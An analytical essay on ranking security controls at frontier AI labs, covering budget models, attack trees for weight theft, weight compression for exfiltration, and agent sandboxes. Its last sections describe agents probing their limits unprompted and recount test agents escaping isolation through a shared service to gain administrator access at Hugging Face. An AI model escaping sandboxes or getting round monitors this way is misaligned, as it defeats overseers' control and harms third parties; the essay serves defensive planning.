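Luck changes the attacker's best strategy. Kovenock and Roberson cite work by Derek Clark and Kai Konrad in which greater force improves the odds of winning a target without guaranteeing it, and the attacker does best by attacking every target. In an experiment that Kovenock and Roberson ran with Roman Sheremeta, attackers struck a single random target more than 80 percent of the time when greater force always won. When luck played a part, they often departed from the theory, attacking all the targets less than 30 percent of the time and a single one almost 45 percent of the time.

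A lab has some reason to spend money defending routes other than the cheapest one for an attacker, because an attacker who can't compare the routes may try a more expensive one. The lab also gains from keeping its defences hard to predict, for example by choosing at random which accounts and servers to audit each week. Random audits won't stop an attacker who already knows the cheapest route and can finish before an audit reaches it.

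### How much to spend in total

So far the budget has been fixed at $3 million. The best-known model for setting a budget is by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. An organisation has one set of information to protect. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. If the organisation spends *z*, the probability falls to S(*z*, *v*), with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. The organisation chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

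(v − S(z, v))L − z

Here L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. It is best to stop spending at the point where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S:

- v / (αz + 1)^β
- v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is provably always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without further spending.

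One of their examples shows why the share is so low. An organisation expects to lose $400,000, and spending *z* dollars divides that loss by 1 + *z*/100,000. The first $100,000 halves the expected loss, saving $200,000. A second $100,000 would reduce it to about $133,000, saving only $67,000. The organisation should stop at $100,000, which is 25 percent of the original expected loss.

The 37 percent ceiling applies to the expected loss, which is much smaller than the value of the weights. If a theft would cost a lab $500 million and has a 6.2 percent chance, the expected loss is $31 million and the ceiling on spending is about $11 million. That is only an upper limit, and with the four invented controls, the lab should spend only $3 million.

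Later work weakened the rule. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, which relied on changing several of the original assumptions. Willemson found functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but make it worth spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

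This can happen when spending doesn't run into diminishing returns until the threat is almost gone. Suppose an expected loss of $10 million falls steadily to zero as an organisation spends $9.9 million. Each dollar spent prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the organisation should spend the full $9.9 million, although it gains only $100,000 overall. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37 percent result to many more functions, but accepts that it doesn't always hold. A lab would have to know the shape of its own function to rely on the rule. Willemson also points out that nothing ties the two original families of functions to any real system.

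Gordon and Loeb's result also depends on being able to spend in small amounts, but a lab can't buy a third of an egress limit. The next table shows the best purchase from the four invented controls at different losses, assuming that the chances of theft cover the whole period for which the controls last:

| Loss from a theft | Best purchase | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Under $37 million | Nothing | $0 |
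| $37 million to $53 million | Login | $1 million |
| $53 million to $146 million | Egress limit | $2 million |
| $146 million to $1.25 billion | Login and egress limit | $3 million |
| $1.25 billion to $1.71 billion | Login, egress limit and insider programme | $6 million |
| Over $1.71 billion | All four | $7.5 million |

If the loss is $40 million, the expected loss is about $2.5 million. The best purchase costs $1 million, about 40 percent of the expected loss, which is above the supposed ceiling.

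The right budget depends heavily on whose losses go into this table. A lab that loses its weights loses some of its lead over competitors, but people outside the company bear the harm if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $500 million and everyone else $1.5 billion. The lab would spend $3 million if it considered only its own loss, but it should spend $7.5 million to account for the full $2 billion. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US Council of Economic Advisers, gives such outside losses as a reason why private companies may rationally invest less in security than society would want.

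Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, where an organisation would no longer judge by averages alone. A risk-averse organisation would spend more than the model's optimal amount. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor argument for limiting a frontier lab's budget.

The model's more useful result comes from the second family of functions, where the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend because protecting it may cost more than the protection is worth. In one example, spending is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack is between about 10 and 70 percent. A lab with a copy of its weights on a badly exposed server may likewise do better to delete the copy than to defend it.

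### Waiting to see what attackers use

Some organisations leave known weaknesses open until someone attacks them. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009) shows that this can be rational. The defender in the model knows the possible threats but not which one will be cheapest for the attacker. In each round, the attacker exploits the weakest link. The defender sees which link was attacked and can fix it. The attacker then moves on to the next weakest link, and this continues until attacking is no longer profitable.

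An attack can show the defender which flaw to fix, which would otherwise be expensive to find out. Suppose a company has ten possible flaws and knows that attackers can profit from one of them, but not which. Fixing all ten in advance costs $1 million, or $100,000 each, while fixing one in a hurry after an attack costs $150,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as the attack does less than $850,000 of damage. According to Böhme and Moore, the case for waiting gets stronger the less the defender knows about coming attacks, and weaker as late repairs become more expensive.

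This argument for waiting is weaker when the attacker steals model weights. The damage from one theft could be hundreds of times the $850,000 limit in the example. The lab can fix the flaw afterwards, but the thief still has the model and may not need to come back. A lab that doesn't notice the theft also suffers the loss without learning anything from it.

Waiting makes more sense for agent infrastructure where the lab can undo the damage, such as a sandbox that holds only test data and has no path to the weights or to customers' data.

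A lab can also learn which link is weakest without suffering a real attack. A red team can find it, and so can outside researchers, as Hacktron's did at OpenAI. Learning from incidents at other labs costs even less. Böhme and Moore's model therefore supports paying for tests before paying for many uncertain fixes, even where the loss would be too great to wait for an attack.

### Signs of a bad ranking

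The best check on a ranking of controls is whether the attacker's easiest route got harder after the lab spent the money. If a red team still gets in the same way at about the same cost, either the lab bought the wrong control or the control isn't working.

On the estimates that allow for attackers using AI, the remote route starts at $295,000 and the supplier route at $330,000. If the controls add the same amounts as before, strong login alone would raise the cost of the cheapest route by only $35,000, compared with $500,000 on the old estimates. With both login and the egress limit in place, the theft would cost $1.33 million instead of $2 million, and the supplier route would be the cheapest. The supplier programme would then add $465,000, whereas it added nothing on the old estimates. A lab can tell that its estimates are stale when its red team completes steps for far less than the tree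 predicts, or when the estimates refer to AI models that are two or three releases old.

**Controls may not be independent.** Suppose one administrator account can switch off both the login checks and the egress limit, and an attacker can take it over for $400,000. The attacker can then turn off both controls and use the remote route at its original cost of $500,000, for a total of $900,000. The lab has spent $3 million to raise the attacker's cost by $400,000, and protecting that account should now come first. Warning signs include an account, login service or vendor that appears in the plans for several controls, or an outage that disables more than one.

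Researchers who find the egress limit too slow may keep a working copy of the weights on a server it doesn't cover. A thief who reaches that copy faces only the login control, so the theft costs $1 million again, as it did before the lab bought the limit. The signs of such workarounds are a growing list of exceptions, colleagues sharing accounts, and weight files turning up outside the approved store. If the lab punishes workarounds, staff tend to hide them. It is usually better to ask what the staff were trying to do, and to include the cost of a faster approved method in the control's price.

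Security controls need upkeep. If nobody is responsible for a control, new servers and accounts get added without it, its alerts go unread, temporary exceptions never expire, and nobody knows when it was last tested. Each control in the plan should have a named person with the authority to fix it, and a date for its next test. If no one will take responsibility for a control, the lab shouldn't count its benefit in the attack tree.

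### When to redo the ranking

A lab should recalculate the tree on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and sooner if:

- a new AI model makes an attack step much cheaper;
- an intrusion, at the lab or elsewhere, uses a route that the tree omits or prices too high;
- the lab stores weights in a new place, takes on a supplier with access to its systems, or gives agents new permissions;
- a control fails a test or falls well behind schedule;
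- the lab trains a much more capable model, which would do more harm if stolen.

After each purchase, the lab should also recalculate how far each estimate can move before another route binds. After the $3 million purchase, the remote route costs an attacker $2,000,000 and the supplier route $2,050,000. If the estimate for compromising a supplier falls from $600,000 to below $550,000, the supplier route becomes the binding one. A drop of less than 10 percent in that estimate therefore justifies a new calculation, whereas the cost of recruiting an insider could fall by almost half without changing the binding route.

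*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for adjusting spending as threats change. It extends Gordon and Loeb's model so that each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely, and security declines by about 18 percent a year without new spending. In simulations of an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year and loses an average of $10,000 per breach, adjusting spending as attacks arrived produced up to 15 percent more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. The gain was under 3 percent when the organisation started with strong security.

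Frequent small breaches are very different from a single theft of weights, so the percentages may not carry over to a lab. But the organisation in the model responds to attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. A lab can likewise treat a run of failed attempts on its suppliers or staff as a reason to recalculate early.

The lab should price a half-finished control at what it would cost to complete. If it has already spent $2 million of the $3 million for an insider-threat programme, and can't recover the money, it should compare the programme with other controls that cost $1 million. The programme may be worth finishing at that price even if it was a poor choice at the start. But finishing it won't raise the cost of the attacker's cheapest route unless that is the insider route. If the lab most fears an attacker who takes the cheapest route, it should spend the last million elsewhere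 until the insider route becomes the cheapest.

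## Ranking the controls on model weights

The invented lab had three routes to defend and four controls to choose from, but a real lab has many more of both. RAND's 2024 report sorts its 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, into nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that already has a patch |
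| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a flaw in the login software itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
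| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the lab builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Distillation is on the list because RAND counts imitating a model as well as copying it.

RAND also asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with only standard security, so they resemble leaf values before a lab has added any controls. Eight vectors scored 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal syndicates but higher for states. A lab that worries only about criminals can leave those eight out of its tree.

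The experts largely agreed about the first four categories, which cover ordinary digital intrusion, and about less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what states can do. A lab should therefore use wider ranges for the values it assigns to state attackers in its attack tree.

### What each control does to the tree

RAND's recommended controls change an attack tree in different ways. The last column gives the security level at which each one first appears in RAND's lists.

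| Control | Effect on the tree | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking copies of the weights and limiting where they are | Removes routes | SL2 |
| Fewer people with access | Removes routes | SL3 |
| Hardware-enforced egress limit | Strengthens a leaf that all routes share | SL4 |
| Patching | Strengthens routes that use known flaws | SL1 |
| Login with physical security keys | Strengthens the stolen-credentials route | SL2 |
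| Insider-threat programme, including vetting | Strengthens the insider route | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | Strengthens every route through the servers, but needs years of work in its strongest form | SL4 |
| Completely isolated facilities | Strengthens or removes most remote routes, but needs years of work | SL5 |

Once a lab removes a route to the weights, it no longer has to defend that route. But normal work creates more copies of the weights. A lab saves checkpoints, or snapshots of a model in training, so that it doesn't lose the whole run in a crash. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, each checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model", and existing standards don't do enough to control access to checkpoints.

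The risk from people with access adds up in the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance per year of bribing, blackmailing or hacking any one person who can copy the weights. With 1,000 such people, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 63 percent. With 100 people it is 10 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent.

This calculation supports the experts who wanted access cut to the low tens of people, but RAND describes a way to get most of the benefit without that cut. Staff can work with the weights through restricted software that lets them run experiments but makes copying hard. A lab could then let 1,000 people use the weights but only 30 copy them.

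### How long it takes to move the weights out

The time a thief needs to move an invented 2-terabyte model past an egress limit depends on the cap and on how far the thief can compress the file first:

| Cap on outgoing data | Full size | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |

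A slow theft gives the lab more time to notice, but a cap only delays the loss if the lab isn't monitoring transfers. If the lab has a 1 percent chance of detecting the transfer on any given day, a 231-day theft succeeds 10 percent of the time and a 23-day theft 79 percent of the time. To bring the shorter theft's chance of success down to about 10 percent, the lab would have to raise its daily chance of detection to 10 percent.

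RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both could be right about different systems, because a cap has to let the lab's legitimate output through, and some systems send out far more than others. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a public service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, so a single cap high enough for this traffic would let the whole invented model out in 16 hours.

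The lab could instead divide the service into 1,000 groups of servers and cap each one at 3 gigabytes a day. A thief would then need about 670 days to steal the weights through one group, but still only 16 hours if they controlled all of them. The groups therefore need separate administrators and credentials, or one stolen account could give a thief control of every group.

A cap suits internal research better, because far less data has to leave. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would keep the weights in small isolated networks, each inside a single facility, and use hardware to limit what leaves them. The limit relies on the weights being much larger than the output that must leave, and the standard calls for other controls where they aren't. A lab can reduce the output by, for example, sending out only the final results of an experiment.

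The limit slows the lab's own transfers too. Moving the 2-terabyte model to another site at 100 kilobytes a second would also take 231 days, so under the standard, staff carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. The standard says this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress models up to fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a stolen model further, because it doesn't have to work until the thief has unpacked and retrained it.

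Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They shrank it to about a fourteenth of its size, which they describe as 16-fold compression, and briefly retrained it. The compressed model scored 54.9 percent on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

A model nearly five times as large did worse. When it was compressed to about a tenth of its size, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent on a test where guessing gives about 25 percent. It had received only a twentieth as much retraining, so a patient thief might recover more of the lost performance. Brown and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be compressible 100-fold or more. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't fully test whether such a model still worked.

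Tenfold compression is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, though a cautious lab could check whether its cap would hold at 30-fold. A service's type of output can matter more than compression. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, hiding a 3.6-terabyte model in the normal traffic of a text-only service would take about 16 years, or six months with 32-fold compression. If the service also sends images, those times fall to about four months without compression and four days with it. A lab can avoid much of this added risk by generating images and speech on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the main model.

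Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training made the compressed file 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add about two days at most to a 23-day theft.
- **Rearranging the weights at intervals.** The aim is that pieces stolen on different days won't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a cheap way to undo this for a single layer of a model, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.
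- **Adding a hidden watermark.** The mark records where and when a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

Supporters of the watermark favour it because it is cheap and fairly robust. But it doesn't make theft any harder, so it adds nothing to the attacker's cost in the tree. It helps after a theft, when a lab that finds a stolen copy can use the watermark to learn which route to close. Halving the cap on outbound data would achieve far more, because it would double the time any theft takes.

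### One tree, two attackers

The best order for these controls depends on the attacker. The next table gives invented chances of success for a criminal syndicate and for a top-priority state operation, before and after each control. The syndicate's starting values are the ones used earlier for the whole tree.

| Control | Leaf it changes | Syndicate | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and patching | Steal staff credentials | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.95 to 0.8 |
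| | Reach the weight store | 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.8 |
| Fewer people with access | Recruit someone with access | 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.6 to 0.3 |
| Egress limit | Move the data out | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.3 |
| Isolated facility with special hardware | Reach the weight store | 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.9 to 0.3 |
| | Recruit someone with access | 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.6 to 0.2 |

The chance of compromising a supplier stays at 0.1 for the syndicate and 0.8 for the state. Counting each shared leaf once gives these chances of theft:

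| Control bought alone | Syndicate | State |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 86% |
| Login and patching | 2.7% | 82% |
| Fewer people with access | 4.8% | 83% |
| Egress limit | 1.5% | 29% |
| Isolated facility with special hardware | 2.1% | 39% |

Login and patching remove more than half of the risk from the syndicate but only about a twentieth of the risk from the state. The state has several routes that are each likely to work, so making one harder barely reduces the risk. Only controls on steps that many routes share reduce it much.

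The egress limit ranks first against both attackers, but the best second purchase differs. With the limit in place, adding login and patching lowers the syndicate's chance of success to 0.7 percent, while adding the isolated facility lowers it to 0.5 percent. The lab would have to spend years building the facility for a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Against the state, login and patching would leave the risk at 27 percent, but the isolated facility would cut it to 13 percent.

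These results assume that every copy of the weights is behind the egress limit. If one copy isn't, the state's chance of success returns to about 86 percent. Finding stray copies therefore comes first in both rankings:

| Rank | Against organised criminals | Against a top state operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete stray copies and cut access | Delete stray copies and cut access |
| 2 | Egress limit in software, with strong login for the accounts that can change it | Egress limit in hardware |
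| 3 | Strong login and patching everywhere else | Isolated facilities and confidential computing |
| 4 | Insider-threat programme | Government-style vetting, with two people present for sensitive work |
| 5 | Isolated facilities and special hardware | Further work on login and patching |

Different estimates could change the middle ranks, but login and patching would probably keep their positions. In the earlier cost example, strong login added $500,000 to the cost of stealing credentials. That is half the budget RAND assumes for one syndicate operation, but only 0.05 percent of the $1 billion it assumes for a top state operation.

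A low rank for login and patching in the second column means that more work on them, once they are sound, does little against this attacker. A lab still can't skip them. RAND's SL5 includes every control from the levels below it.

### Finish the basics, or start the slow work?

RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending on the next. The intrusions of 2026 support this advice. Hacktron's researchers reached an OpenAI code repository through an unpatched flaw and a login that gave too much access. A lab with the same gaps would gain little from a shielded building.

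Sophisticated controls also depend on basic ones. For example, a lab can't limit how much data leaves a server that isn't in its inventory. Many of RAND's experts independently stressed implementing the basic controls well, because these let a security team see and control everything else.

Basic controls help even against states, which can mount far fewer top-priority operations than standard ones. If a standard operation can no longer reach the weights, a state has to decide whether to use one of its few top-priority operations on the model.

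A lab that builds early may also build the wrong thing. The *SL5 Standard* is a first draft, and its open questions include whether private companies can vet staff well enough and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state. The US standards agency NIST released its first public draft on AI data-centre security only in mid-2026, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

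The main reason to start the slow work now is time, more than money. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the standard, wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding they need it, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist. Labs have to approach chip makers while a chip's basic design is still open, because security features take years to develop and, according to the standard, "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively".

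Labs can already buy a form of confidential computing, but it doesn't meet this goal. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, part of the protection depends on a separate processor. Vendors generally don't claim that their commercial products resist physical attack. Gekker and colleagues report estimates of 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists tampering by a state. A lab that needed such hardware by January 2030 would have to start by July 2028 on the short estimate, and by January 2026, which has already passed, on the long one.

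Gekker and colleagues also refer to a timeline of at least five years for SL5, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Its main concern is a lab close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even on the Task Force's schedule, SL5 could be ready only after a lab has built the model it is meant to protect.

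Vetting can take years to set up as well. Ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs, and Gekker and colleagues point out that such checks can't reveal problematic contacts with foreign intelligence. Deeper checks may need new laws or a government programme. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave some support to both positions. They ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing and running weights eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that compares importance with the effort required and the work already under way.

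The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the early stages of slow projects are mostly design, site selection and talks with suppliers. Suppose these stages cost $5 million, and there is a 20 percent chance that the lab will need the finished project by 2030. Starting now is worthwhile if being late would cost more than $25 million, as it probably would for a frontier model. RAND makes the same exception to its own advice, saying a lab that must climb several security levels within a few years may need to begin the slowest measures in parallel.

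A lab should therefore spend most of its current budget on the controls in the first column of the ranking. It should also fund the early stages of any control in the second column that would take longer to build than the warning time it expects. It can postpone advanced measures that it could install quickly. Software work is also easier to postpone than construction, since AI will probably speed up programming more than it speeds up building a shielded data centre.

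### What the labs have promised

None of the three leading American labs has publicly committed to SL5. Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend at most roughly SL4, and both treat it as a goal for the whole industry. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" security standard and leaves a stricter "Critical" one for later. It doesn't specify which attackers the High standard should stop, so outsiders can't easily place that standard on RAND's scale.

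Critics say the companies have no real plan to secure the weights that will matter most. They think a model that makes a lab's staff ten times as productive would call for SL5. If a rival could immediately steal such a model, the developer would lose the lead that might have let it slow down for safety. They doubt that any company could reach SL5 in less than about two years, even if it rushed, and they note that the published policies let companies lower their safeguards if competitors do.

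This criticism fits the second ranking well, because a lab that aims for SL4 is planning for standard state operations, not for the top-priority ones that a model of this kind would attract. The critics accept that SL5 would slow a company down and that adopting it alone would be costly. They ask companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if competition were not a concern. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly does this by separating what it recommends for everyone from what it will do alone, but it still recommends SL4.

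Labs also show signs of preparing without committing. The *SL5 Standard* thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, for their contributions, although it says that this doesn't imply endorsement. With modest effort, a lab could show that it is serious by publishing which slow projects it has started and when it expects to finish them.

The wording of a security commitment can leave whole attack routes uncovered. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. An outsider who takes over such an employee's computer may gain the same access, so the insider exclusion can also apply to some outside attacks. In an attack tree, the outsider's route would include a step that the standard doesn't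 cover.

### When the secret fits in a conversation

All these rankings depend on the weights being a very large file. In a 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including watching a screen over someone's shoulder, getting employees to talk about their work, and learning secrets from former staff.

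Insights have no "size defense", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. A two-kilobyte description of a training method would pass through a cap of 100 kilobytes a second in a fiftieth of a second, and an employee could memorize it. If moving the secret out always works, the syndicate's chance of success in the invented tree rises from 6.2 to 15 percent. The egress limit, which was the best purchase against both attackers, becomes almost useless.

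Compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, ranks first. Suppose a training method has four parts, a thief needs them all, and the chance of recruiting any one employee is 5 percent. If a different person knows each part, the chance of recruiting all four is about 1 in 160,000, assuming the attempts are independent. If one research director also knows the whole method, the thief's chance of getting it is at least 5 percent. Compartmentalisation therefore protects the method only as well as the lab controls the people who work across compartments.

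Basic controls also move up the ranking. Insights are on laptops, in chat messages and in shared documents, so a lab can't protect them by guarding a few servers. Experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. In 2023, an intruder took design details from OpenAI's internal forum without needing to reach the systems where the company kept its models.

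| Control | Rank for weights | Rank for insights |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Near the top | Near the bottom |
| Compartments | Useful | First |
| Staff training, vetting and exit procedures | Middle | Near the top |
| Login, patching and control of laptops and phones | High against criminals, low against top states | High |

The strictest protections for insights restrict people's lives more than those for weights do. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict travel policies and reviews of what staff publish. The fifth level adds on-site housing and bans remote work on the protected insights. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so dividing information into compartments can slow the work it is meant to protect.

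A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. The choice should also depend on how long an insight will stay valuable. Some insights give a lab an advantage for only weeks before rivals discover them independently, and a facility that takes years to build would be finished too late to protect them.

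## Ranking the controls on systems that run AI agents

A lab can keep its model weights in a few guarded places. Agent infrastructure is harder to guard this way because a lab may run thousands of agent jobs a day, each in its own sandbox that may last only minutes. Software creates these sandboxes from a template and hands out their credentials in bulk, so one mistake in the template affects every job.

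The workloads also share internal services. For example, agents that write code need to install software packages, and a lab may supply these from its own server so that sandboxes don't have to contact the internet. A flaw in that server is a common-cause failure for everything that uses it.

An agent may also probe its limits without an outsider's help. RAND sorts attackers partly by budget, but here the lab itself pays for the agent's computing time, and the agent starts inside the network. The chance of success is therefore a better measure for this tree than the attacker's cost.

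A cap on outgoing data does little to protect passwords or algorithmic insights, because both are small. But a lab can cancel a stolen password and rebuild a damaged server.

### A tree for an agent that goes out of bounds

The goal at the top of this tree is for an agent, or someone who has hijacked it, to reach a system it should not.

- Reach a forbidden system (AND)
  - Start the attempt (OR)
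    - Hijack the agent from outside
    - Probe the limits unprompted, as the agent itself
  - Get past the limits (OR)
    - Use a network path that someone left open by mistake
    - Go through a shared internal service
    - Use a credential that opens too much
    - Break out of the sandbox onto the machine that runs it
  - Finish before anyone stops the agent

At both OR nodes, the lab's defense is only as strong as its weakest branch. Training an agent not to probe does little against a hijacker, and a stronger sandbox doesn't help if a shared service provides a way around it. The AND node at the top gives the lab three layers of defense, and the attack fails if any one of them holds.

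Every route requires finishing before anyone stops the agent, so this step is a shared leaf, just as moving the data out is in the weights tree. Monitoring makes this step harder, but only for the workloads it covers.

### One credential for 500 workloads

Suppose a lab runs 500 workloads, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per month of leaking its credential, perhaps by writing it to a log that others can read. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

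1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39, or 39 percent

This chance is the same however the lab issues its credentials, but the damage is very different:

| Arrangement | Average number of workloads exposed per month |
|---|---|
| One credential for all 500 | 197 |
| Ten credentials, each for 50 workloads | 24 |
| A separate credential for each | 0.5 |

If all 500 workloads share one credential, any leak exposes all of them, whereas with separate credentials an average of one workload is exposed every two months. A shared credential also makes an intrusion harder to investigate, because the logs show the same name for every workload. The lab also can't cancel the shared credential without interrupting every workload.

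Separate credentials reduce the damage from a theft only if each one gives access to less than a shared credential would. If all 500 give the same access to the same service, a thief needs only one of them. Credentials that expire quickly help against an outsider who finds one in yesterday's logs, but not against a running agent, which always has a valid one.

A lab can also issue separate credentials and then store them all in one place. OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, stores customers' API keys (the passwords that programs use to call AI models) in a service called Console. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4 percent of Console users and may have exposed their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

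Some users then found charges of hundreds of dollars on their accounts, and a few reported more than $1,000, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode та «накрутили» користувачам рахунки* (2026). Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed had leaked. OpenCode linked the breach to a large-scale distillation attack. Stolen keys help attackers distill a model because they can query it at another customer's expense and under that customer's name.

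If a store that holds all 500 credentials has a 1 percent chance of a breach each month, it adds an average of five exposed workloads a month, ten times as many as the workloads' own leaks. Basic controls would have helped OpenCode's customers. OpenCode could have deleted the keys from the old system before retiring it. Customers could have used a restricted key for each project and set a spending limit, as the security firm Safeguard advised afterwards. Safeguard also told customers to test that their old keys had stopped working, since an attacker can still use a key that someone forgot to cancel.

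### What OpenAI changed after its agents got out

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past their network isolation through a shared internal service and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but OpenAI concluded that this was not enough when workloads could reach something else that did. A lab therefore has to list every service a sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on. Suppose a sandbox can reach six services, each with a 5 percent chance of a flaw that provides a way out. The chance of at least one way out is 26 percent. Halving the chance of a flaw in every service lowers this to 14 percent, while removing four of the services lowers it to 10 percent.

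OpenAI had already tried a narrower repair. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had misused the same service, it rebuilt the service, stopped giving new workloads a shared credential for it and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Separate credentials would not have been enough, because agents could still get out through the service itself.

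OpenAI also concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It wrote that the fundamentals, including least privilege and strong authentication, are as vital as ever, but that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Patching, for example, could not have stopped the agents from using the previously unknown flaws they found, because no patches existed. Only another layer of control could have stopped them.

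Most of what OpenAI then changed was basic:

| Change | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations | Basic | Ordinary firewall rules do this |
| A second layer of network isolation, outside the sandbox and independent of it | Sophisticated | It matters mainly against an attacker who can beat the first |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for risky code | Sophisticated | Few ordinary companies need them, though any lab can buy them |
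| Isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services | Basic | This is least privilege applied to software |
| A common standard of monitoring for all research systems | Basic | Any organisation should log activity on all its systems |
| Tools to halt any evaluation quickly | Basic | The idea is an off switch, although OpenAI has to build the software |
| Automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Sophisticated | It is specific to AI and uses a lot of computing power |

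The virtual machines are the hardest to rank because the technology is well understood, but running one for every risky workload is a specialised precaution. A common alternative is a container, which limits what a program can see but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes an engineer warning that a flaw in that core could let a program break out of its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives a program another barrier to get through.

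The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, blames the escalation on one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed. By that account, the most important failure was in a basic control. But OpenAI's models had also become better at finding ways around controls, so the lab needed both to limit the service's access and to put a second barrier behind it.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

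OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating through the shared service and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. An outage on 4 July led to the repair described above, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

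The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its own role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communications were. OpenAI had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

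Buying another detection tool wouldn't have solved that problem. OpenAI has since set a rule that responders to its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, so the whole process should take about an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from a first foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers.

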